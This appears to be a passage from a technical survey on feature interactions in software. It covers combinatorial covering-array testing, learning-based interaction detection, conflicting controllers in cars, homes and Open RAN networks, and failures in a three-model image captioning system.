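Abal and colleagues looked only at options, but failures can also depend on the values a program receives while it runs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted all the conditions that had to hold for a failure to occur. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two.

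One study analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, added data on network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by no more than the stated number of conditions.

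| Conditions, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pattern is similar across the data sets, although the share of failures that needed only one condition varies widely. Most failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. By 2019 there were ten data sets, and still no failure in them needed more than six, according to SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre. Among 3,045 reports of security flaws that let an attacker put a system out of service, 93% needed a single condition and all needed at most three.

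These cases are not random samples either. The medical figures come from 15 years of recalls in the United States, but only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough detail to count the conditions. If the poorly documented failures tended to involve more conditions, the figures understate how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. The browser and server figures, which come from early releases of Mozilla and Apache, may overstate it, because the researchers counted a condition when a report did not make clear whether it was necessary.

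Another reason for caution about the limit of six is that bug databases could miss failures that need more conditions. A failure that needs eight will rarely happen, and the person who sees it may be unable to reproduce or describe it.

Kuhn and colleagues had expected failures in finished products to require more conditions than failures in software still under development, because testing should already have removed the simple ones. The network security products fit this expectation, with only 17% of their failures requiring a single condition, but the medical devices' failures were among the simplest. The 2010 guide suggests that testing and use gradually remove simple failures and leave the harder ones.

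It also offers a possible explanation for the general pattern. A program responds to different conditions through decisions in its code, and most decisions depend on few variables. Of 7,685 decisions in the software of two types of aircraft, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two, although one depended on 19. The failures usually depended on more variables than the decisions did, perhaps because a program may have to pass through several decisions before it reaches the faulty code.

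### Ten options, six tests

If most failures result from a combination of only a few settings, testers don't have to try every configuration. They can choose a small set of tests in which every combination of t settings appears at least once. This is called t-way testing, and the set of tests is called a covering array. When t = 2, the tests must cover four cases for every pair of options: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

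The 2010 guide uses the example of a word processor with ten effects for highlighted text, each of which can be on or off, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The ten effects form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so a tester has 180 pair settings to cover. Each test covers 45 of them at once, so a few tests can cover many of them.

Six tests are enough. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), part of the documentation of the mathematics software SageMath, gives a construction in which every option is off in test 1. Each option is on in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two options have the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so this works for ten options. Here, A to J stand for subscript, superscript, underline, bold, italic, strikethrough, emboss, shadow, small caps and all caps, and 1 means on.

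| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any two options, the tests include every pair of settings. Both options are off in test 1. Each is on in three of the same five tests, so they must be on together at least once, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Their sets of three differ, so each option is also on in some test where the other is off.

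The six tests do not cover every combination of settings for three options. Subscript, strikethrough and small caps are never all on together, so the tests would miss a bug that needs all three. No six tests could cover every combination, because there are 120 sets of three options with eight settings each, or 960 combinations, and six tests can cover at most 720. The guide gives 13 tests that cover all 960. According to the guide, testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

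Pairwise testing has worked well in some real projects and badly in others. For the software that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, tests covering all pairs of input values detected over 80% of the bugs that made the planner give a wrong plan or fail to find one, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination of settings for any t options grows slowly with the total number of options. For 34 on/off options, which allow 17 billion configurations, 33 tests cover every combination of three. The number of tests grows much faster with t and with the number of values each option can take. Kuhn and colleagues estimated in 2004 that 20 inputs with ten values each might need 20,000 tests to cover every combination of four. That is feasible only if software generates and checks the tests.

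Testers also have to know what the right result is. The simplest check is whether the program crashes, but the weather and smiley plugins garble a post without crashing. To find such faults automatically, testers have to write down what the output should look like, the same work that limited du Bousquet's tool in the telephone contest. In one smart card project, programmers wrote such requirements into the code as checks, and combinatorial tests then found 80% to 90% of the errors.

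These tests can also miss failures that depend on the order of events. A single test with both plugins on covers that pair but runs them in only one order, and it passes if that order is harmless. Kuhn and colleagues said in 2004 that the method might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Most telephone features depend on such sequences. For instance, the race between automatic callback and automatic recall depends on when two people act. The 2010 guide has separate arrays for covering the order of events.

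Feature models also complicate the choice of tests. The word processor does not allow subscript and superscript together, so tests 2 and 3 cannot run as they stand. Dropping them would leave other pairs untested, such as subscript with underline, so the tester would have to look for a different set of tests.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", because in several studies such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It adds that they are not guaranteed to find all defects.

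Testers often build Linux with as many options on as possible. This would have revealed only 49 of the 98 bugs, because the other half needed at least one option off. For very large systems, Abal and colleagues suggest starting from that configuration and turning off one option at a time. With ten options, this takes at most ten tests and finds any bug that needs one option off, no matter how many others must be on. It would have found 94 of the 98 bugs. It would miss a bug that needs two options off, which the six tests above would catch.

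They proposed this after studying the first Linux bugs, so its success on those bugs is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that it would have missed only two of the 55 bugs they later collected from the other systems. They also cite a comparison by Medeiros and colleagues, in which turning off one option at a time found more bugs in large systems than testing all pairs of options did. None of the t-way methods in that comparison could handle the whole Linux kernel. The rules of the feature model often prevent testers from turning off just one option, so they need a program to find the nearest permitted configurations.

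### Predicting interactions from earlier products

In *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications*, Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz (2021) tried to learn from existing products how to warn developers, before testing begins, about problems between two features being combined for the first time. One of their examples is an email program with optional encryption and forwarding. If someone receives an encrypted message and forwards it to a third person whose key she does not have, the program sends it as plain text.

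Their method, FINCH, works as follows:

1. A tool explores the existing products with symbolic inputs, which stand for any possible value, and records the paths that the programs can take. For each path it notes the functions called and the conditions that held.
2. Checks in the code identify the failing paths. For forwarding, a path fails if the message arrived encrypted and left unencrypted.
3. A learning algorithm works out which functions and conditions tend to appear in failing paths.
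4. The trained model classifies the paths of a new product as normal or failing.

Khoshmanesh and colleagues tested FINCH on three small product lines, for email, elevators and a mine pump. FINCH identified all 19 of their known unwanted interactions, but the model may simply have recognised interactions it had seen in training. For a harder test, they removed all the data about one interaction at a time, trained the model on the rest, and checked whether it could detect the missing interaction. The best of three learning algorithms again detected every interaction, while the other two detected 86% of those in the email program.

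In the email program, only 101 of about 13,700 paths failed, so a model that labeled every path normal would be right more than 99% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy on failing paths and the accuracy on normal ones. With all the data, the email models scored 100%. With only the five most informative functions, the models still identified every failing path, but 42% of the paths they flagged were normal. With a quarter of the information about each new path withheld, the method still worked fairly well for email and elevators, but not for the mine pump.

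FINCH depends on someone having already written the checks in step 2, such as the check that a message which arrives encrypted does not leave as plain text. Most large configurable systems have few such checks, so Khoshmanesh and colleagues built a second version, GOLDFINCH, that works without them. It looks for places where one feature stores a value in memory and another reads or overwrites it, and reports the pairs of features that do this most regularly.

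A bug in BusyBox shows why shared memory is a useful clue to feature interactions. The command that lists files has one option for sorting them and another for listing folders inside folders. The second option includes a function that frees the memory used by a list once the program has finished with it. The function follows links from the first entry to the end, which works only if that entry is the start of the chain. Sorting can put a different entry first, so the function starts partway along the chain and never frees the entries before it. Forwarding similarly breaks the assumption about the number dialled that screening relies on.

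GOLDFINCH found 17 of the 19 interactions in the three product lines. It also found the shared memory behind three of four known BusyBox bugs when run on short programs that reproduced them. The fourth bug was an unused variable, so there was no data flow to detect. The researchers then ran GOLDFINCH on the current version of BusyBox's core utilities, whose 139 features form 9,591 pairs. It reported one real dependency between different features, which they did not consider a bug in that version, and one false alarm. Two features can legitimately share a variable, so without a specification a developer still has to decide whether the interaction is unwanted.

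Kolesnikov and colleagues tried to predict effects on speed in a similar way. They measured every configuration of two real systems, an encryption library and a database, and compared the results with the calls between features. Features that called each other also affected each other's speed, which greatly reduced the number of combinations worth measuring. But their attempts to predict automatically which features would affect each other's speed mostly failed. As with the shared variable, a call means that two features are connected, but not that the connection matters. In the streaming example, encrypting a short log entry requires a call but takes too little time to measure.

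Khoshmanesh and colleagues considered only pairs of features. They argue that it is extremely rare for three features to interact in a way that no two of them reveal, and they cite a telephone case study in support. The bugs that Abal and colleagues collected give less support to this claim, since 22 of the 98 needed three or more options.

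## The 2010s to 2026: features that meet through the physical world, in cars, homes and radio networks

GOLDFINCH can look for two features that share a variable because the variable appears in the code. The programs for a heater and a motorised window may share no variables and exchange no messages, so that neither contains any trace of the other, but both devices change the temperature of the room.

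### Devices that share a room

Kästner and colleagues describe a home with separate controllers for a heater, a ceiling fan and the windows. Warm air from the heater moves through the fan's draught and out of an open window. Suppose the heater should keep the room at 21 degrees, and the window should open whenever the air is stale. Each works correctly alone. On a cold day with stale air, the window opens and the room cools even though the heater is running at full power.

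This is a feature interaction by the formal definition, but the base system, N, is different. For a telephone feature, N is a network that engineers built and can describe, while for a heater it also includes the air in the room, the walls and the weather outside. A tool that composed the two control programs and searched every state would miss the interaction unless it also had a model of the room.

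Such a model is hard to write because, to specify how much each controller changes the temperature, an engineer would need the physics of air flow, the layout of the house and the behaviour of every other controller. Kästner and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They add that even with a perfect model, the engineer could reason only about the whole house, not about one controller at a time. They quote Michael Jackson, who designed Distributed Feature Composition with Zave, as saying at a seminar that the physical world "has no compositionality". This is too strong if taken literally, since the electricity that two heaters draw adds up, but knowing what the heater and the window each do to a room is not enough to work out their combined effect.

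Engineers can still find some conflicts without any physics. Listing each device's goal shows that the heater and the air conditioner work against each other. Listing what each device uses or controls shows, for example, that a smart switch controls the socket that powers a space heater, or that several devices compete for the residents' attention. The lists identify pairs worth examining, but they don't show how serious a conflict is in a particular house.

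Developers can write rules for the conflicts they find, such as disabling cooling while the heater runs, or averaging the target temperatures when two devices request different ones. Home systems can also measure the result and adjust, as when a thermostat responds to a cold room without any information about whether a window is open. This makes the house more comfortable but can also hide the conflict. If the heater is powerful enough, the room stays at 21 degrees with the window open, and the only symptom is a higher electricity bill.

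### One rule for each thing a car controls

In a car, many features act on the same brakes, engine and steering. In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, Bocovich and Atlee (2014) cite the 2010 Toyota Prius, in which the software for different braking features interacted badly. They write that this reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to several crashes and injuries.

Telephone switches settled most conflicts by ranking features. Bocovich and Atlee instead write one rule for each controlled variable, meaning a quantity that the software sets, such as acceleration or steering angle. A small program called a resolver applies the rule. Suppose the car is slightly over the speed limit and close to the car ahead, and the driver is not touching the pedals:

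1. Cruise control requests an acceleration of +1 m/s² to reach the speed the driver chose. Speed limit control requests −0.5, and headway control, which keeps a safe distance, requests −2.
2. The software sends all three requests to the resolver for acceleration.
3. The resolver looks first for requests from the driver and finds none. It then looks at requests from safety features and takes the lowest, −2. It would consider cruise control only if no safety feature had made a request.
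4. The car brakes at 2 m/s², and the cycle starts again.

Kästner and colleagues summarise this rule as picking the lowest suggested speed, although the variable is acceleration and the driver's requests come first.

The resolver doesn't need a list of known interactions, because its input is a set of numbers that it can process without information about which features sent them or how many features there are. The developer of a new feature only has to specify whether its requests concern safety. Bocovich and Atlee examined 24 features, which form 276 pairs. These features set eight controlled variables, six of which were set by more than one feature, so six rules were enough.

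| Variable | Rule |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Driver first, then safety features, then the rest; take the lowest value |
| Steering | Driver first; take the average |
| Brake pressure | Safety features first; take the highest value, or the average if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | Show every requested setting in turn, so that "on" and "off" make it blink |
| Warning chime | Play the most urgent sound |
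| Cabin air flow | Air quality before temperature; take the highest value |

Marples and Magill's manager for telephone calls also worked without prior knowledge of the features, but it had to choose one feature's whole response. Steering commands can be combined because they are numbers. If one feature steers right because the car has drifted out of its lane, and another steers left because the car is swaying, the average reflects both.

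Bocovich and Atlee proved that no variable receives two conflicting values in the same step. They also proved that a lone request passes through unchanged if the developer's rule meets certain conditions. These proofs do not show that the car drives well. Their case study tested whether a formal language could express the six rules, and they say the rules did not have to be the right ones for that purpose.

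### Where the default gives a poor answer

Some of the rules look questionable even for a single decision. If the driver presses the accelerator while headway control requests braking, the car accelerates. That suits a driver who is overtaking, but not one who hasn't noticed the car ahead. The rule for brake pressure, as written, ignores the driver's requests whenever a safety feature has made one, so a mild request from a stability feature would displace a much stronger one from a driver stamping on the pedal.

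Other problems appear only when the car applies the rules many times a second. Bocovich and Atlee recognised that anti-lock braking and cruise control could make the car shudder by alternately lowering and raising its acceleration. They also noted that their resolvers work independently of one another, even though brake pressure affects acceleration.

In *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017) studied how to resolve interactions among 15 features in a driving simulator. They based the features on public descriptions of Bosch products. In one simulation, cruise control was set to 100 km/h and speed limit control was meant to keep the car under 90 km/h. If speed limit control could only request a new speed, it had to wait until the car exceeded the limit and then slow it down, so the speed kept fluctuating. They fixed this by letting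 a feature specify an upper bound, which the resolver took into account from the start.

Steering and speed needed a different remedy, because a speed that is safe on a straight road may be too high for a bend. The steering resolver passes the next steering angle to the speed resolver, which works out how fast the car can go without exceeding a limit on sideways acceleration. In one test, the car entered a bend at high speed, and sudden steering changes still pushed it over that limit before the speed resolver slowed it down.

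A lane change takes many steps, and a feature that keeps the car in the centre of its lane would steer against it at every step. Averaging the two steering angles could leave the car between lanes. Zibaeenejad and colleagues therefore gave a lane change exclusive control once it has started. The resolvers must first allow the lane change, and they block it if a warning is active. The driver or an emergency feature can still interrupt it, but the lane-change feature has no procedure for recovering from an interruption, so the driver and the other features have to deal with a car that is halfway across.

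The researchers left out anti-lock braking because it applies the brakes in precisely controlled bursts, and a compromise between two finely tuned commands is unlikely to be well tuned. They excluded four of the 22 Bosch features for this reason and left such conflicts to software written for the particular brake or engine.

With these changes, the system coped with a longer test. The car accelerated smoothly from 75 km/h to the limit of 90, braked when a slower car cut in front, and refused to change lanes while another car was in its blind spot. Developers still don't need a list of feature pairs, but these changes require them to know which variables affect each other and which actions the car must not interrupt. The rule also averages steering requests in an emergency, so if one feature steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the car would drive straight into it.

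### Searching for collisions in a simulator

A rule that looks sensible may still fail in some combination of speed, distance and weather. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for such combinations in a system from IEE, a company in Luxembourg. The system had four features:

- adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a safe distance
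- traffic sign recognition
- pedestrian protection, which brakes for people
- automated emergency braking, which brakes for other obstacles

Another component decided which feature's command reached the brakes, engine and steering. IEE's engineers had written two versions of its rules to resolve the interactions they knew about, and the researchers tested both.

Each test specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. A physics-based simulator could take a few minutes to run each test, so the researchers could run only a limited number. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the most promising tests.

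To judge which tests were promising, they scored each one from 0 to 3 for every branch in the decision rules and every safety requirement. Take the requirement not to hit a pedestrian:

1. A score above 2 means that the test has not reached the branch.
2. A score between 1 and 2 means that the test has reached it, but the rules have not yet replaced a command from pedestrian protection with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.
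3. A score between 0 and 1 means that the rules have done so. The score then falls as the car gets closer to the pedestrian.
4. A score of 0 means that the car has hit the pedestrian.

Such a collision might come from a fault in pedestrian protection alone, so the researchers reran the same scene with only that feature switched on. They counted an interaction failure only if the car then avoided the pedestrian. This test applies the formal definition to a single run.

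They compared their score with two simpler ones. The table gives the average number of interaction failures over 20 searches of 12 hours each.

| What guided the search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe overriding and closeness to an accident or other violation | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and closeness to a violation | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three searches exercised every branch of the decision rules. This is a common measure of thorough testing, but here it gave little indication of whether the features worked together. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused the failures, said they had not known about them, and identified ways to change the rules.

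That is good evidence that the method finds real design faults, at least in a simulator. Nobody knows how many other faults the two versions contained, and some of the failures may have had the same cause. Each scene was simplified to one pedestrian, one other car and one sign, as the engineers had suggested. The group then worked on correcting such failures automatically in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020).

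An example from Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also counts against always choosing the lowest acceleration. A car approaches a traffic light that is changing from orange to red. The car ahead speeds up to get through, so cruise control requests acceleration, while traffic sign recognition requests braking. Choosing the lowest value would make the car brake every time, but the researchers suggest that it should brake only if it can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the distance to the car behind, the road and the weather.

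### Programs that tune the same radio cells

A mobile phone connects to a nearby base station, which serves one or more areas called cells. Base stations are part of the radio access network, or RAN. Open RAN lets operators combine hardware and software from different companies in the RAN. It includes a controller on which operators can install control programs called xApps, many of which are learned models. An xApp reads measurements from the network and changes the network's settings every ten milliseconds to one second.

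Companies develop xApps separately and for different purposes, such as saving energy or reducing dropped calls. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, estimate that a cell has more than 2,000 parameters that xApps could change. They also mention sandbox tests that combined an xApp for saving energy with one for increasing throughput, the rate at which data reach users. In those tests, throughput fell by half once the two xApps' decisions began to oscillate.

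The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, distinguishes three types of conflict. Wadud and colleagues found its definitions unclear and supplied examples:

- In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter. An xApp that manages handovers (the transfer of a phone from one cell to another) and an xApp that manages coverage may request different transmit powers for the same cell.
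- In an indirect conflict, an xApp changes a parameter that another xApp does not control, but the change affects a performance measure that the other one manages. For example, the coverage xApp tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, although the handover xApp is responsible for keeping dropped calls low.
- In an implicit conflict, the change affects a performance measure through a connection that nobody has recorded. A load-balancing xApp moves users out of a crowded cell into its neighbours. An energy-saving xApp meanwhile reduces the neighbours' transmit power, so the users who have moved get a poor signal and some handovers fail.

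Not all researchers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts in the same way. For example, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) calls a conflict indirect when engineers can observe a dependency between the parameters themselves, as when switching off a radio changes its transmit power.

### Detecting conflicts from tables

Wadud and colleagues describe a detector that relies on three tables. One lists which xApps control each parameter, another lists which parameters affect each performance measure, and the third lists which xApps manage each measure. The controller also logs recent changes. When a measure falls below its target, the detector does the following:

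1. It looks up the most recent change and the xApp that made it.
2. If that xApp is the only one that manages the measure, it reports no conflict.
3. Otherwise it checks whether the tables link the changed parameter to the measure.
4. If they do, it checks whether any xApp both controls the parameter and manages the measure. If so, the conflict is direct; if not, it is indirect.
5. If the tables contain no such link, it reports an implicit conflict when no xApp controls the parameter, and no conflict otherwise.

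The three examples show what this procedure can detect.

| Change | Measure that gets worse | Link in the tables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coverage xApp changes transmit power | Dropped calls | Yes, and the handover xApp also sets power | Direct |
| The coverage xApp tilts an antenna | Dropped calls | Yes, but the handover xApp does not set tilt | Indirect |
| The energy-saving xApp lowers transmit power | Traffic load | No | No conflict |

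The last result is wrong by the researchers' own definition. The conflict is implicit because the tables do not link transmit power to traffic load. But step 5 reports no conflict, because the energy-saving xApp controls transmit power and the procedure uses the label "implicit" only for changes to parameters that no xApp controls.

Changing step 5 would not solve the problem. If the detector reported an implicit conflict whenever a measure worsened after an unrelated change, it would also report one when the real cause was a crowd arriving for a football match. Like the tables of feature pairs in telephone networks, these tables contain only what engineers have already found, so the detector cannot use them to tell an unknown effect from a coincidence.

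Even the known effects take time to check. Wadud and colleagues estimate that with 20 xApps, the procedure would need about 100 million operations to process a log of a million entries.

### Training a classifier on the same rules

To save time, Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to classify conflicts. One was a graph neural network, which treats xApps, parameters and performance measures as points in a network and learns from the connections between them.

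The researchers needed many labelled examples, which they could not easily get from live networks. Most xApps are proprietary, experiments could disrupt service, and a particular type of conflict may not occur when needed. They therefore created artificial data for systems of 5 to 50 xApps. Their program generated the parameters and measures, randomly chose which xApps shared them, and then changed one parameter at a time for a million steps. The table-based procedure labelled the results.

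At most 10% of the examples involved a conflict, so accuracy was a poor measure of how well conflicts were classified, as in the tests of FINCH. With ten xApps and a medium rate of conflict, the basic graph network classified 97% of the examples correctly. But it scored only 67% on macro-averaged F1, which weights each type of conflict equally and penalises both misses and false alarms. After the researchers added artificial examples of the rare types to the training data, the F1 score rose to 99.8%.

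They also simulated part of central Dublin, with 13 cells, 117 users and two xApps, one to save energy and one to manage handovers. The table-based procedure took 0.41 milliseconds per classification, and the neural networks took about 0.12. The networks agreed with the procedure in 99% to 100% of cases.

Both experiments counted an output as correct if it matched the tables, so a network that learned its task perfectly would also output "no conflict" when an energy-saving xApp disrupted load balancing. The Dublin data contained only direct conflicts and cases without conflict, so they did not test the harder types. The gain was therefore in speed, and with two xApps the slower method was already well within the controller's ten-millisecond limit. Speed would matter more with hundreds of xApps, but the researchers tested no more than 50 and say that larger systems remain an open challenge.

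### Recording each xApp alone

An operator can also observe what an xApp does before installing it. PACIFISTA, a system that Brach del Prever and others published in 2025, runs each xApp alone in a test environment, much as Tsang and Magill recorded telephone features one by one. It records the settings the xApp chooses and the resulting performance as a statistical profile. It then compares the profiles of two xApps to calculate how severe a conflict between them would be. The operator can refuse to run the two together if the conflict would be too severe.

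One way to compare profiles is to measure the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1. Brach del Prever and colleagues used this measure to compare an energy-saving xApp with one that maximises throughput. The amounts of radio capacity the two xApps chose to allocate differed by 0.99. The effect on performance was much smaller in those test conditions, with throughput differing by 0.34 and the amount of data waiting to be sent by 0.13.

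PACIFISTA does not predict how the network will perform when both xApps run, so the researchers added a way to estimate this from the separate profiles. When two xApps set the same parameter, the most recent command applies, so the one that acts more often has more influence. If xApp i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + … + 1/τₙ)

and the prediction for the combined system is

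F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is the share of observations in which a quantity was at most x while xApp i ran alone. Suppose the energy-saving xApp acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10 seconds, so their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If the first kept the allocation at or below ten units 90% of the time and the second did so 6% of the time, the predicted share with both running is 5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 6% = 76%.

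The researchers tested this on Colosseum, a laboratory emulator that includes real radio hardware, with one base station and three users in an imitation of central Rome. They tried three combinations of timing. The largest gap between prediction and measurement in each ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 for throughput and from 0.21 to 0.45 for the allocation of capacity. The 0.45 gap occurred with the combination in the example above.

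They attribute that error to the energy-saving xApp, which changes the allocation in small steps and makes sure users have enough capacity for their requests. As a result, the network seldom reached the low allocations in its profile. The prediction assumes that each xApp decides in much the same way whether or not others are running, but xApps respond to the state of the network, which other xApps change.

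Profiles include performance as well as settings, so they can reveal some effects that are missing from the tables. If lowering the transmit power harms handovers in the test environment, the energy-saving xApp's profile could show it. The conflict with load balancing is harder to catch because neither profile would contain the situation that causes it, in which one xApp moves users into a cell while the other reduces its power.

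### Deciding whether to intervene

Some conflicts disappear on their own, and an unnecessary correction can block a useful change. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, November 2026) tested a program that decides whether to tolerate a conflict, wait, or correct it. The test used a coverage xApp that raises transmit power and an energy-saving xApp that lowers it.

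The program predicts the weakest signal that any user will receive in the next control cycle. It assumes that raising or lowering the power by one decibel changes the signal by the same amount. In earlier simulations, 95% of such predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value. The operator's minimum was −95 dBm, a scale on which numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. This gives three cases:

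- If the prediction is −91.64 or better, the signal should be strong enough even after a typical error, so the program lets both requests through.
- If the prediction is below −98.36, the signal will probably be too weak even if the prediction is too pessimistic, so the program limits the reduction in power.
- In between, it holds back the reduction and waits for the next measurement. After at most two cycles it treats the conflict as one that needs correcting.

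In a simulated network with 13 base stations and 117 users, the researchers compared this with doing nothing and with always giving the coverage xApp priority.

| Policy | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Decisions with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, wait or correct | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

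In one run with 400 conflicts, the program corrected 280, postponed 101 and let 19 through. The researchers report this as 30% fewer interventions than under fixed priority, which corrected all 400. But postponing a request also changes what the xApps do, and if postponements count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%. The improvement in signal strength is clearer, although the signal was still too weak in more than half of the decisions.

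A more ambitious approach is to try each option on a digital twin, a continuously running model of the network, before applying it. This depends on the kind of environmental model that Kästner and colleagues thought unrealistic for a home. A radio network has far more sensors than a home, but its model can still become inaccurate as traffic and interference change. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks the twin's recent predictions against what happened in the network. While the errors are small, the program uses the twin to choose how to blend two requested power levels. If the errors grow too large, it returns to the best setting that has already worked.

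The researchers measured regret, or how far the result fell short of the best possible trade-off between energy and throughput. In simulations where the twin's predictions had drifted by ten decibels, the check reduced regret from 11.19 to 0.55. The fallback reuses a setting that worked earlier, so it works only if the best setting stays roughly the same.

These studies used simulations or a laboratory emulator, and none reports results from a live commercial network. Almohammedi and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which the controller detected and resolved direct conflicts during operation on a small network of programmable radios. But simple rules were of limited use when both xApps served legitimate operator aims, such as saving energy and giving users a fast connection.

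## 2017 to 2021: systems composed of learned models, which have no full specification

Developers use learned models, which are programs trained on examples, for tasks whose rules they can't state. For instance, nobody can write down what makes a good caption for any photograph the way a radio operator can write down that a signal below −95 dBm is too weak. Kästner and colleagues argue that the feature interaction problem is harder in a system composed of several learned models, because engineers have no full specification to check the models against.

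### Three models and one caption

Their main example is a captioning system from Microsoft, which Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014) described in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*. It writes a one-sentence description of a photograph using three models, each trained separately:

1. A detector looks for the 1,000 words that are most common in its training captions, and gives each word it finds a score between 0 and 1.
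2. A language model, trained on more than 400,000 captions, uses these words to write 500 likely sentences. It has no access to the photograph.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph, also takes into account such things as their length and likelihood, and outputs the one with the best total.

This division of work looks sensible. A different team could improve each model, and the models are easy to connect because they exchange only lists of words and sentences.

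Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied how the system fails. For one photograph, which contained no blender, it produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake":

1. The detector listed "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57.
2. The language model combined "blender", "on" and "cake" into the sentence. By likelihood, the sentence came 108th out of 500.
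3. The ranker chose it anyway.

The detector wrongly reported "blender", but with a low score. The language model then wrote an odd sentence from input that should not have included the word. The ranker had the photograph and could have rejected the sentence, although Kästner and colleagues considered the other leading candidates weak too. An engineer with the budget to improve one model cannot tell from this trace which one to choose.

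The formal definition of an interaction doesn't determine whether these models interact, because the models have no specified properties to satisfy. For example, nobody requires the detector to be right about every word, or the ranker to make up for every bad list of candidates.

### A correction that made the caption worse

Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The system captioned it "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", which is wrong only about the computer. Nushi and colleagues then replaced the detector's output with a corrected list.

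| Word | Detector's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| teddy | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| computer | 0.91 | removed |
| bear | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| wearing | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| keyboard | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| glasses | 0.63 | 1.0 |

With the corrected list, the system described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. There was no person in the photograph.

According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the higher score for "glasses" also contributed, by favouring sentences that mention glasses, but they say the cause is hard to establish. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, in which improving one part makes the whole worse.

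### What each repair was worth

To find out how often repairs help, Nushi and colleagues simulated better models by paying online workers to correct each model's output for 1,000 photographs. The workers fixed the detector's lists of objects and activities, and removed the language model's sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. They also looked at each photograph and picked the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The researchers then ran the system with these repairs and, in separate tasks, had workers rate the resulting captions.

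| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but repairing the ranker helped more. This is partly because people repaired the ranker by picking the best of ten captions, which is almost the same as choosing the final output. Even so, for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. The figures are also based on repairs of human quality, which a real engineering team might not achieve.

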